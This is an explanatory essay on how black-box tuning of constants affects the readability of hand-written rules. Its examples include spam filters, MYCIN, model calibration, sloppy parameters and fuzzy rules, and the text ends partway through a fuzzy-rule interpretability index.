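# Does hand-written code stay legible once its parameters are tuned by black-box search?

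## Hand-written programs, tuned constants and what it means to read them

Much of the software that makes decisions consists of hand-written rules, each with a formula, a limit and an action to take when the result crosses the limit. Spam filters, chess programs, medical advice systems and the safety filters around chatbots all contain such rules. People often prefer them to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of unlabelled learned numbers, because anyone who can read code can see how a rule reaches its result. But engineers often write the formula and leave the weights and limits to an automatic procedure, which tries many settings and keeps the ones that score best. This leaves the formula unchanged, but it is less obvious how much a reader can still learn from it.

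Take a small, made-up message filter. It has two inputs, each running from 0 to 1: A measures how closely the wording resembles known abuse, and B how suspicious the links look. Its author wrote:

```
risk = 0.7 * A + 0.3 * B
if risk > 0.5:
    block the message
```

The author can defend every number. The weights add up to 1, so `risk` is a weighted average and stays between 0 and 1 like its inputs. The limit sits halfway. Wording, in the author's judgement, matters rather more than twice as much as links. A reader can also work out a guarantee: links alone never block a message, because B contributes at most 0.3. Now a search tunes the three numbers on a pile of sorted messages, and the program becomes:

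```
risk = 0.413 * A + 1.872 * B
if risk > 0.9061:
    block the message
```

The arithmetic is no harder than before, and a reader can recover some of the lost meaning by hand. Dividing all three numbers by 2.285, the sum of the new weights, changes no decision and gives weights of 0.181 for wording and 0.819 for links, against a limit of 0.397. Links now count more than four times as much as wording, and the old guarantee is reversed. The most abusive message possible, with no links in it, scores only 0.181 on this scale and goes through, while a link score above 0.484 blocks a message by itself.

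A pencil calculation does not show whether anybody intended this. Links may be the better sign of abuse. The sorted messages may have come from a week with a lot of phishing. Or the wording score may have a bug, and the search shifted weight to B to make up for it, which is called compensation. Any of these could have produced the same three numbers.

### What the search can and cannot change

The formula, the comparison, the blocking action and the choice of A and B as inputs make up the program's *structure*, which the search cannot change. The values 0.413, 1.872 and 0.9061 are *tuned constants*, set by a search rather than by a person's reasoning. The search tries to raise an *objective*, a single score such as the share of sorted messages that the filter handles correctly. A search that uses only this score is a *black-box search*. It tries a setting, runs the program, records the score,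 and keeps or moves towards the settings that did better. The program is a black box to the search, though not to a human reader, because the search uses none of the code, labels or comments. Nothing therefore keeps the new numbers consistent with the meanings given there.

Search methods differ mainly in how they pick the next setting to try. Random search draws settings at random and keeps the best; *Applications of Gaussian Processes at Extreme Lengthscales* (2023) classes it as non-adaptive, because earlier trials have no influence on later ones. Evolutionary search generates new settings by varying or recombining those that have scored well so far. Bayesian search fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, then tries the point where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. This is most useful when each trial takes a lot of time or compute, and *Bayesian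 Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021) reports a decisive win for it in a 2020 competition. SPSA, which nudges all the constants at once, is covered with the chess program that made it prominent in this area. The choice of method matters little to someone reading the finished program, because all of these methods return numbers and a score. *Discovering Multiple Algorithm Configurations* (2023) treats them as interchangeable.

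SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, is a full-scale version of the opening rule. It contains hundreds of small named tests, each with a score. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the scores of all the tests that a message matches and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a limit, 5.0 by default. A genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, set the scores in versions up to 3.0.0. Later versions use a perceptron, a one-unit neural network, to do the same job faster, according to Apache SpamAssassin. The perceptron learns by gradient descent, following the slope of its error, so it is not strictly black-box search, but someone reading the resulting file is in much the same position either way.

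A header in Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* states the objective, roughly one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages, but the file does not include the data behind the scores. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes that data as about a million messages, which some 15 volunteers sorted by hand. Each score therefore reflects those volunteers' mail, but a reader cannot tell from the score what that mail contained.

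### Five questions for a tuned program

"Legible" is too vague to test because it covers at least five separate abilities, and a program can support one while preventing another.

The first is *trace*, or whether a reader can follow, step by step, how the program reached an output. Under the tuned rule, a message with A at 0.8 and B at 0.1 scores 0.330 plus 0.187, well below 0.9061, so it passes. Under the original numbers it scored 0.59 and the filter blocked it. Anyone can check both sums, so tuning has not made the rule harder to trace.

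*Name* concerns whether each part still does what its label or comment says. The variable `risk` used to be an average between 0 and 1, but it now runs up to 2.285 and mostly measures links. If the author left a comment saying that wording matters most, the comment is now false, though this doesn't affect how the program runs. In a well-known case from SpamAssassin, the test BAYES_99 fires when the filter's statistical component puts the probability of spam at 99 to 100%, yet it can have a lower score than BAYES_80, which indicates a weaker suspicion. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that messages with a very high probability tend to match many other tests too, so the tuning can lower the score of BAYES_99 to avoid false alarms and still catch the spam. The test's name still correctly describes when it fires but can mislead readers about how much it counts.

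*Reason* is whether anyone can say why a constant has its value, beyond the fact that it scored best. The author could give a rough reason for 0.7. For 0.413 there is only the record of the search, and even that cannot single the number out, since doubling all three constants would leave every decision and every score unchanged (in statistical terms, the values are not identifiable). SpamAssassin's file lists DRUGS_DIET, a test whose name suggests diet-drug advertising, with the scores 2.660, 0.757, 1.831 and 0.337. According to Slamming Spam's *Default Scores Assigned*, these apply, in order, to local tests only, network tests added, the statistical component added, and both added. The same test weighs nearly eight times as much in one installation as in another. Other tests may take over some of its work, but the file contains no reason for any of the four numbers.

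*Prediction* means that a reader can foresee the program's behaviour on new inputs, or at least what it can never do. The tuned filter does well on this. Both weights are positive, so a worse link score never unblocks a message, and a message with B below 0.263 always passes, whatever its wording. These statements hold even for messages the search never tried. A reader derives them from the structure and the constants together, which takes more work as the number of inputs grows.

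The last is *edit*, whether a reader can change or remove a part and know what will happen. Suppose the link checker becomes too slow and the team deletes B. With the original numbers, the filter still blocks any message with a wording score above 0.714, but with the tuned numbers A alone can never reach the limit, so the filter silently stops blocking anything. Somebody would notice this in a three-line program, but the effect of one deletion is much harder to predict in a file of several hundred scores that were fitted together.

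### Lipton's three senses of transparency

The best-known analysis of the term "interpretable", *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning procedure, as when one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution.

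Trace is less demanding than simulatability because it requires following only one decision, not the whole model. Lipton makes a related point about decision trees, where the path to a single answer may be short even though the tree is enormous. Name is close to decomposability. Lipton warned that even the weights of a linear model are fragile in this respect, because the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Reason overlaps with algorithmic transparency but requires more. A proof that a search had found the best setting would establish that 0.413 scores highest, but it would not explain what about messages makes that value the best. Prediction draws on simulatability, and edit has no direct counterpart among the three.

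Later writers have changed Lipton's scheme in ways that matter for tuned programs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three terms but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. The tuned filter meets that definition without any examination of the search, which Lipton's definition requires. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, nests the three senses, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The tuned filter fits this nesting poorly, because a child with a calculator can simulate it but nobody can explain its parts. Experiments on people have the same gap between simulation and explanation. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) quizzed people on the output of a formula and on how it behaves as one variable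 moves through an interval. These questions test whether people can trace and predict a formula, and a person could answer them all correctly without any idea why a coefficient has its value.

Lipton also denied that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough rule list is harder to grasp than a compact neural network. He asked that anyone claiming interpretability define it first.

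### The claim that readable rules are auditable

The strongest case for written rules is that people can read them and therefore audit them. Each decision has a short list of named causes, so an auditor can recompute the decision, dispute one cause and get it corrected without changing the rest. Because the structure is small and explicit, a machine can also check a property over every possible input, which testing on examples cannot do. On this view, it hardly matters where the numbers came from, because the auditor can see them.

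*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for mental-health chatbots. Two clinicians settled four checks on a chatbot's replies, for example that a reply to someone in crisis must include a crisis resource. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the conversation, a plain text match settles a sixteenth, and fixed rules turn the sixteen facts into a verdict. The team proved seven properties of the rules with a logic solver and separately checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. A revision then made the guardrail worse, raising the share of replies it blocked on 500 borderline prompts from 6.0% to 16.0%. The team could trace the cause by recombining the old and new rules and facts. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one outcome in 500, while applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies.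 Most of the increase therefore came from the reworded questions to the language model, and hardly any from the clinicians' new rule.

Learned detectors cannot be read the way hand-written programs can. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that guard models meant to check text against a written rule still flag the same case when experimenters replace the rule with an unrelated one or delete it.

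Still, it is an assumption that readability helps with auditing. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether their recorded derivations help an independent auditor find and correct errors. The derivations also show which facts led to a verdict, but not whether those facts are true.

Other guardrails again depend on constants. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) scores each action of an automated system as a weighted sum of the risks in the tool, its arguments and the context, and requires human approval at or above a threshold. This is the opening rule with one more input. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) promise that every decision by *NEXUS*, their monitor for AI agents that use software tools, traces back to a named rule, a finding about an argument or a crossed threshold. They set the thresholds at 0.75 and 0.70, but 0.30 and 0.10 separated safe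 plans from unsafe ones equally well and only slightly changed which interventions were chosen. A person whose request fell on the wrong side of 0.75 would therefore get a complete trace of the decision but very little explanation of why the line was drawn there.

### Rules without reasons, before any tuning

The search is not to blame for all of this, since constants that people set by hand are often based on little evidence. *Xkernel* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines fixed numbers in the Linux operating system, including a limit on how many storage requests to collect before sending them to the disk. The developer who introduced the limit in 2011 noted that 16 worked efficiently and added, "32 also works in my tests." With the limit at 128, one workload on a hard disk wrote data 54 times faster than at the current default of 32. The note is still useful, because a later reader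 can learn from it what the developer was trying to achieve and roughly how to repeat the test.

The classic study of what a readable rule can leave out concerns MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules from physicians, and its builders designed it to explain its reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. When MYCIN asked a question, a user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, then type WHY again to see the goal behind that rule. Few programs since have given a better trace of their reasoning.

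William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found them inadequate. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a patient under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it, because the rule base had never included that reason. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar case, a rule for combining two antibiotics that omits the fact that each strengthens the other. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled knowing what all the words in the tetracycline rule meant without understanding why it was correct. He gives the age there as 7, not 8. A reader can't tell from either wording which age is right, but a reader who knows the medical reason at least has some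 indication of what to look up.

Some numbers in MYCIN's rules were also easy to misread. One rule links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis and also requires the patient to be over 17. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but it looks like medical evidence. Another rule gives the bacterium *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4 as the cause of meningitis in patients on steroids. Clancey found that such numbers generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. The 0.4 therefore has no single meaning that anyone could check against hospital records, though a reader would take it for a probability.

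The missing reasons also made the rules hard to change, and hard to set aside when an exception was justified. A doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent stained teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception. When Clancey's group rebuilt the rules to separate strategy from medical knowledge, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what individual clauses were for. A constant found by search has no author who can explain it, so a reader has only the objective, the data and whatever log somebody kept.

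## What the mathematics of fitting says about a tuned constant

The made-up message filter has no known right answer, so nobody can tell whether its large weight on links is a case of compensation. Statisticians have studied the same problem in calibration, the fitting of computer models to measurements, using cases where the right answer is known. Their simplest example has a single constant.

### An efficiency that depends on where it was tested

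Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this "simple machine" in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014). It turns effort, x, into work. Without friction it would deliver 0.65 units of work for each unit of effort, and this is its efficiency. Friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the true output is 0.65x/(1 + x/20). Suppose the author of a program forgot about friction and wrote:

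```
output = theta * x     # theta is the efficiency
```

A search then finds the θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors on four noiseless measurements, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For a formula of the form θx, the best value is Σxy/Σx², where y is the true output. Here that is 16.736/30, or about 0.558.

| Effort x | True output | Output per unit of effort | Error with θ = 0.558 | Error with θ = 0.65 |
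|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.619 | −0.061 | +0.031 |
| 2 | 1.182 | 0.591 | −0.066 | +0.118 |
| 3 | 1.696 | 0.565 | −0.022 | +0.254 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 0.542 | +0.065 | +0.433 |

The fitted θ is a weighted average of the third column, with weights 1, 4, 9 and 16. It measures how much work the machine delivered per unit of effort during the tests, mostly at high effort. Fitting the same machine on x = 1 and 2 alone gives an "efficiency" of about 0.597, and the value changes only because the tests are different.

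A search that tried the true value, 0.65, would discard it. The squared errors for 0.65 add up to 0.267, against 0.013 for 0.558. The tuned constant is wrong because it compensates for the missing friction.

The comment in the code is now false, so the program fails the test of name. The value 0.558 comes from the friction and the choice of tests, neither of which appears in the program. Suppose a later engineer trusts the comment and adds the missing friction term but keeps 0.558. Every output would then be 14% too low, and the sum of squared errors would rise from 0.013 to 0.188. Because the program would perform worse even though its formula was now correct, an engineer who checked only the score would probably remove the friction term again.

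More data doesn't correct the error in a constant fitted with an imperfect model. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports fits to noisy measurements over several ranges of effort. With unlimited data, the fitted efficiency settles at 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2, at 0.565 for 0.1 to 4, and at 0.529 for 2 to 6. With 91 measurements in the highest range, the estimate is 0.528 with a stated uncertainty of 0.007, but the true value is about seventeen times that uncertainty away.

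It is also hard to guess which constants the error will distort. O'Hagan also fits a formula for an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. One constant is the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, and the other controls the cooling, with a true value of 0.413. Fitting the early part of the curve gives 10.57 and 0.159, and a predicted peak temperature of 19.4, when the true peak is 12.2. Fitting a longer stretch gives a less accurate heating rate, 12.77, but a more accurate cooling constant, 0.401, and a much more accurate peak, 11.9.

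A reader can sometimes catch the fault from general knowledge. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) consider a falling ball simulated with gravity at 10 metres per second squared. A formula without air resistance fits best with gravity at 7.41, and anyone who remembers school physics will see that something is missing. No textbook gives the right weight for suspicious links in a message, so the same fault would go unnoticed there.

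### Putting the error into the formula

The obvious remedy is to add a term for what the formula leaves out. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan did this for the simple machine by adding an unknown error function, so that output = θx + δ(x). They described δ with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of a smooth curve, centred on zero. The fitted θ then no longer has to account for all of the friction.

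O'Hagan reports that this made predictions inside the tested range accurate, and that they improved with more data. The uncertainty about θ became much wider, as it should, and stopped shrinking around a wrong value. But the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65, and predictions at x = 6, beyond the data, did not improve with more measurements. In the figures Li and Xiong quote from the 2014 work, the average estimate with 31 measurements was 0.535, further from the truth than an ordinary fit over nearly the same range.

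For any θ, setting δ(x) to the true output minus θx makes the sum θx + δ(x) exactly right. Even perfect measurements would determine only the sum and not the split between θ and δ, so θ is not identifiable.

Knowledge about friction did help. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the error to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, which raised the average estimate to 0.641. Li and Xiong object that such precise conditions are hard to come by. Their looser condition is that the error averages zero over the low efforts, from 0.2 to 1, where the simple formula is nearly right. With it, their method gives 0.629. It reaches 0.650 exactly only when someone supplies the true average error over the whole range, which nobody would normally know. In each version, the estimate improved because a person understood something about what the formula had left out, which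 nobody could have learned from the score.

An error term can do better than this. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) tests one on simulated blood flow, using a simplified formula with two constants, the resistance and the elasticity of the arteries. Fits without an error term set both constants too low. Fits with one gave ranges that contained the true values for every simulated individual, though some ranges were wide. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) found that fits without the term were both biased and overconfident on the same kind of model. So the term reliably makes the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but how close the constant gets to its true value depends on the problem.

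A smooth pattern in the errors left after fitting is also a warning sign, and it is easy to check. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, recommends adding an error term when such a pattern appears. The errors for θ = 0.558 in the table show one, starting negative and ending positive, whereas random noise would scatter them. But a black-box search receives only the total error, so the pattern is lost unless somebody saves the individual errors.

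### Two weights that do one job

Compensation happens only when the formula has a mistake, but a constant can also lose its meaning in a correct program if two parts do the same job.

Suppose the message filter counts the links in a message and, separately, the different web addresses those links lead to. In most messages the two counts are equal or nearly so. When both counts equal n, the score is 4n whether their weights are (3, 1), (1, 3) or (5, −1), so a message with two links to two addresses scores 8 under all three settings. If the sorted messages contain few exceptions, the three settings have almost the same objective value, and which one the search returns depends on chance.

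A reader who sees the weights (3, 1) would conclude that links matter three times as much as addresses. The same reader would conclude the opposite from (1, 3), and would conclude from (5, −1) that extra addresses are a sign of innocence. The sorted messages support none of these conclusions, only that the two weights add up to about 4. Neither the size nor the sign of one weight means anything by itself, so both the name and the reason fail, even though each count is computed exactly as its label says.

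The three programs score unusual messages differently. A message that repeats the same link twenty times scores 61 under (3, 1), 23 under (1, 3) and 99 under (5, −1). A reader can still predict these scores from the code, but can't infer that anyone has checked them, because the tuning data contained hardly any such messages.

The measured effect of deleting a part is just as arbitrary. If the team drops the address count and keeps the other weight unchanged, an ordinary message loses a quarter of its score under (3, 1), loses three quarters under (1, 3) and gains a quarter under (5, −1). Ablation, the practice of switching off one part at a time to measure how much it contributes, would therefore give three different results for the same feature. Retuning the remaining weight after the deletion brings it to about 4 in every case, with almost no loss. This shows that the address count was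 redundant, which ablation alone cannot show.

Chess programs have many overlapping terms of this kind, as the section on Stockfish describes. In other programs the redundancy is exact. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives an example from LoRA, a method that adapts a language model by training two small matrices, A and B, and adding their product to the model's weights. Four constants control the training: an overall scale, the starting size of A, and a learning rate for each matrix. Doubling A's starting size and its learning rate while halving the overall scale leaves training unchanged, under a mild assumption about the training algorithm. A change in the overall scale can be offset in a similar way by changing B's learning rate. Only two combinations of the four constants matter, so two published recipes may describe the same training run even if one uses a scale of 32 and the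 other 16. Reward functions also have exact redundancies, since some changes to them leave the best behaviour the same.

### Sloppy parameters

An overlap between two counts is easy to spot, but with dozens of constants the overlaps involve whole groups, and comparing labels two at a time doesn't reveal them. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues tested how common this is in 17 published models of processes in living cells, such as daily rhythms and metabolism. The models had between about ten and more than two hundred constants each. For each model, they calculated how much its behaviour changes when the constants move together in different combinations.

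For the link counts, such a calculation finds that raising both weights by 1 changes the score of every message with a link in it, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes almost nothing. Gutenkunst and colleagues call a combination of parameters "stiff" if the model's behaviour is sensitive to it and "sloppy" if it is not. In a sloppy model, the sensitivities span a huge range, with no clear gap between the combinations that matter and those that don't.

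All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the constants could move more than a thousand times further along the sloppiest combination than along the stiffest for the same change in behaviour. The stiff combinations usually mixed many constants, so a reader could not divide the list into important and unimportant ones.

One of the models describes how cells respond to growth signals. Its builders fitted 48 constants to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and every constant was still uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Even so, the fitted model made precise predictions about what the cells would do when a drug blocked part of the pathway, and experiments confirmed some of them.

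Gutenkunst and colleagues also considered the reverse case, where biologists measure the constants directly, which matters more for anyone who edits a tuned program. To match the fitted model's precision on one prediction that involved 24 constants, biologists would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%. The prediction became useless if any one of about 18 of these constants was known only to within a factor of 1,000, even when the other 23 were precise. Each constant was still better known than after the original fit, but the fit had also fixed how the constants balance one another. Replacing one tuned value with a better-founded one can destroy that balance.

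Fitting to more of the same data helps less than one would expect. In a calculation with a hundred times as many data points as constants, many constants in most of the models still had an uncertainty above 100%. Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should focus on predictions and worry less about the values of constants. They also note that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to isolate each constant would remove it. For the link counts, this would mean collecting messages that repeat one address many times.

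These are models of cells, written as differential equations, and a hand-written scoring rule may not behave the same way. The same group had already found the pattern in models of the forces between atoms and in sums of exponential curves, so it is not limited to biology. An engineer can easily test a particular program by changing its constants in different combinations and measuring how far the score falls.

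### How much a search can write into constants

The simplest kind of black-box search can put only a limited amount of information about the objective into the constants it tunes. Suppose an engineer lists K settings in advance, scores them all and keeps the best. Anyone with the list can recover the result from the winner's position in it, and specifying that position takes at most log2 K bits. The result therefore carries at most about 10 bits about the objective if there were a thousand candidates, and about 20 if there were a million.

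A program with a hundred constants of 12 bits each holds 1,200 bits in those constants. If random search fills them with the best of a million draws, at most 20 of those bits come from the scores, and the rest come from chance. If a reader asks why the 37th constant is 0.413 and not 0.391, the answer will often be chance, and the reader would find no other reason in any record of the search.

The limit is looser when the search uses earlier scores to choose later settings. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) analyses searches that store only one setting and, after each trial, either keep it or replace it. Each trial has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit, and fixing all 1,200 bits would take at least 1,200 trials. A search that stores and ranks all its trials can gain more information. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*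 (2016) gives an upper bound of log₂(m!) bits for m ranked trials, or about 8,500 bits for a thousand. Real searches need not approach this bound, but it is already seven times the capacity of the hundred constants, so the limit constrains long searches very little, though it is informative for short ones.

The one real advantage of a short search is that its score predicts performance on new data more reliably. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, cite the tuning of settings as a prominent example of repeatedly reusing the same test data, which can inflate a score. They show that the harm is limited when everything learned from the data so far has a short description. If it fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possibilities, and the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor.

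Suppose the engineer has 10,000 sorted messages, drawn independently from the filter's normal traffic. For one setting fixed in advance, a standard inequality gives a chance of at most about 3 in 100 million that its measured accuracy is more than 3 percentage points from its true accuracy. The bound rises to about 3 in 100,000 for the best of a thousand settings, and to about 3 in 100 for the best of a million. The engineer can be fairly sure how often the filter will be right on similar traffic without knowing which messages it will get wrong or what any weight means. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same principle to obtain guarantees for language models, by compressing everything that training changed into as little as one number.

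### One number that can hold any dataset

A program with only one tuned constant may still be hard to read, because how much information a constant can hold depends on how many digits it has. In 2018, Steven Piantadosi published an equation that can be fitted to any set of points by adjusting one constant, and used it to draw an elephant. Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) stresses that the constant needs extreme precision.

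Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains how such a constant works. Take the three values 0.31, 0.75 and 0.08, and write their digits one after another to make 0.317508. The first two digits give the first value. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole number leaves 0.7508, which begins with the second value, and doing it again leaves 0.08. Boué does this in binary and then replaces the multiply-and-drop step with a smooth formula:

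```
f(x) = sin²( 2^(x·τ) · arcsin(√α) )
```

Here x is the position in the list, τ is the number of bits kept for each value, and α is the single constant that holds the data. With suitable values of α, the formula reproduces drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

The constant α does not compress the data. Encoding fifty values of 8 bits each takes about 120 decimal digits, and encoding a thousand takes about 2,400. *spfit*, a small software package that applies the method, fits the rise of atmospheric carbon dioxide with one constant of almost 1,700 digits. The formula also cannot predict, because past the end of the stored list it produces values unrelated to the data, as Boué shows for a time series.

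Ordinary programs can't do this by accident, because they store numbers with at most about 16 significant digits. But the constructions still show that a program can't be judged by how many constants it has. Its capacity is the number of constants multiplied by their precision, so a hundred 12-bit constants can hold as much information as one 1,200-bit constant. Rounding helps because it lowers the precision. If rounding 0.413 to 0.4 doesn't lower the score, the dropped digits carried nothing useful, and a reader has less to explain.

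The constructions also show that passing the test of trace guarantees little. A person with a calculator can follow every step of the formula, from α to the elephant, and find nothing in it that corresponds to a trunk.

### Few bits can have a large effect

Parameters that hold only a few bits can still have a large effect, and those bits need not be meaningful. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems. They froze the model and trained only 13 new 16-bit numbers, 26 bytes in all. The training signal was whether the final answer was right. Accuracy on a standard set of word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers instead raised it to 95%.

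The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In a second series of experiments, the same model scored 88.2% on those problems before any training, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. Over six sets of problems, most of them harder, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained. The 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training, using 208 bits, a sixth of what the hundred constants above can hold.

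None of the 13 numbers has a descriptive name that could be right or wrong, because each one multiplies a fixed random matrix, and the results shift weights throughout the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. If so, 13 numbers are enough only because the model already contains so much, and they are meaningless without it.

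Unlike a black-box search, this training follows gradients inside the model, but it receives just as little information from outside. Thinking Machines estimates roughly one bit per attempted solution, or 320,000 bits for a run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. Morris and colleagues also found that, for the same total number of bytes, fewer numbers stored at 32 bits gave better results than more numbers stored at 16.

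The effect a few bits can have depends on the structure around them. In `output = theta * x`, tuning `theta` can only change the slope of a line, however many digits `theta` has. A constant that steers a large frozen model can select among behaviours that no reader of the program has seen listed. Both programs may have one line of readable code and one tuned number, but only the first gives a reader any idea of what the number could do.

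### A poor measurement in a readable program

A defender of hand-written rules can accept all of this and still call it irrelevant, because few people read a program to measure friction. They want to know what the program will do, and they can see that from `output = 0.558 * x`. Doubling the effort doubles the output, positive effort never gives a negative result, and anyone can check a disputed figure in seconds. Work on calibration is compatible with this view. Li and Xiong separate physical parameters, which have a true value in the world, from tuning parameters, whose "true" value is whatever makes the model fit best. O’Hagan makes the same distinction. A tuning parameter can't be a false measurement, because nobody presents it as a measurement.

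The reply is right that a reader can trace the program and predict its output. But the reader can't tell from the code whether that output will be correct. At an effort of 20, the program gives 11.2 and the machine delivers 6.5. The code doesn't reveal this error because the tests stopped at an effort of 4 and the code doesn't include friction.

Name is easy to repair. The comment could read "slope fitted on x = 1 to 4, friction ignored; refit if the formula changes". That is true, gives part of the reason for 0.558, and would have stopped the engineer who added the friction term from keeping the old constant. The two link weights need a shared comment, because a comment on either one alone would mislead. It has to explain that together they add about 4 points per link and that the split between them is arbitrary.

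## Fuzzy rules whose words are redefined by tuning

A fuzzy rule is an ordinary sentence, such as "if temperature is high then open the valve a little", and the program stores numerical definitions of "high" and "a little". Engineers have used fuzzy rules since the 1970s, at first mainly to control machinery. The rules appeal to them because people who know the machinery but not the code can read them. A search that tunes the rules usually changes the definitions and leaves the sentences alone, which can make the words false. These words are part of the rule itself, unlike a false comment, which anyone who notices it can correct without changing what the program does.

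### How a word gets its numbers

An ordinary condition is either true or false, but a fuzzy one can be partly true. A *membership function* gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a word applies to each value. A common shape is a triangle with three constants, a, b and c. The degree is 0 up to a, climbs in a straight line to 1 at b, and falls back to 0 at c:

```
degree(x) = (x - a) / (b - a)    if a <= x < b
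          = (c - x) / (c - b)    if b <= x <= c
          = 0                    otherwise
```

Take a made-up cooling system that measures temperature in degrees above a target. Its author defined "normal" as (−5, 0, 5), "high" as (0, 5, 10) and "extreme" as (5, 10, 15), and wrote three rules:

```
if temperature is normal  then keep the valve closed      (0%)
if temperature is high    then open the valve a little    (20%)
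if temperature is extreme then open the valve wide        (80%)
```

At 8 degrees above target, the temperature has a membership of 0.4 in "high" and 0.6 in "extreme". The program averages the valve settings, weighted by membership, and opens the valve to 56%. Suppose a search then changes only the definition of "high", to (1, 6, 12).

| Degrees above target | "High" before | "High" after | Valve before | Valve after |
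|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 16% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 32% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 56% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 80% | 65% |

At 10 degrees the temperature counts as fully extreme, and the rule for extreme temperatures sets the valve to 80%. But the valve opens to only 65%, because after tuning 10 degrees also counts as somewhat high. A reader could not work this out from the three sentences, whose wording has not changed.

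In *Genetic Tuning of Fuzzy Rule Deep Structures Preserving Interpretability*, Casillas, Cordón and colleagues (2005) call a rule's sentence its surface structure, and the sentence together with the definitions of its words its deep structure. The sentence is what makes fuzzy rules attractive, but a reader who has only the sentence will be wrong about what "high" means after tuning. With the definitions as well, the reader can still trace every decision with a pocket calculator.

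Editing also becomes riskier, because all the rules that use a word share one definition of it. Suppose an engineer still thinks "high" means 0 to 10 degrees and adds a rule that alerts the operator whenever the temperature is at all high. The operator will get alerts at 11 degrees but not at half a degree.

### Measuring how far a word has moved

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, proposed an index, GM3M, to measure this kind of damage. It is the geometric mean of three measurements that compare each tuned triangle with the original.

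They first limit how far each point may move. The left foot, a, may move up to half the distance between a and b in either direction, and the right foot, c, up to half the distance between b and c. The peak, b, may move at most halfway towards either foot. For the original "high", a must therefore stay between −2.5 and 2.5, b between 2.5 and 7.5, and c between 7.5 and 12.5. The tuned triangle (1, 6, 12) is within these limits.

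The first measurement, δ, concerns the displacement of the peak. It is 1 minus the distance the peak has moved, divided by half the width of its permitted interval. The peak of "high" moved by 1 out of a possible 2.5, so δ is 0.6. The second, γ, compares the triangle's left-right ratio, (b − a)/(c − b), before and after tuning, and divides the smaller ratio by the larger. The original sides were 5 and 5, and the tuned ones are 5 and 6, so γ is about 0.83. The third, ρ, divides the smaller area by the larger. The areas are 5 and 5.5, so ρ is about 0.91. The index is then

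```
GM3M = cube root of (δ · γ · ρ) = cube root of (0.6 × 0.83 × 0.91) ≈ 0.77
```

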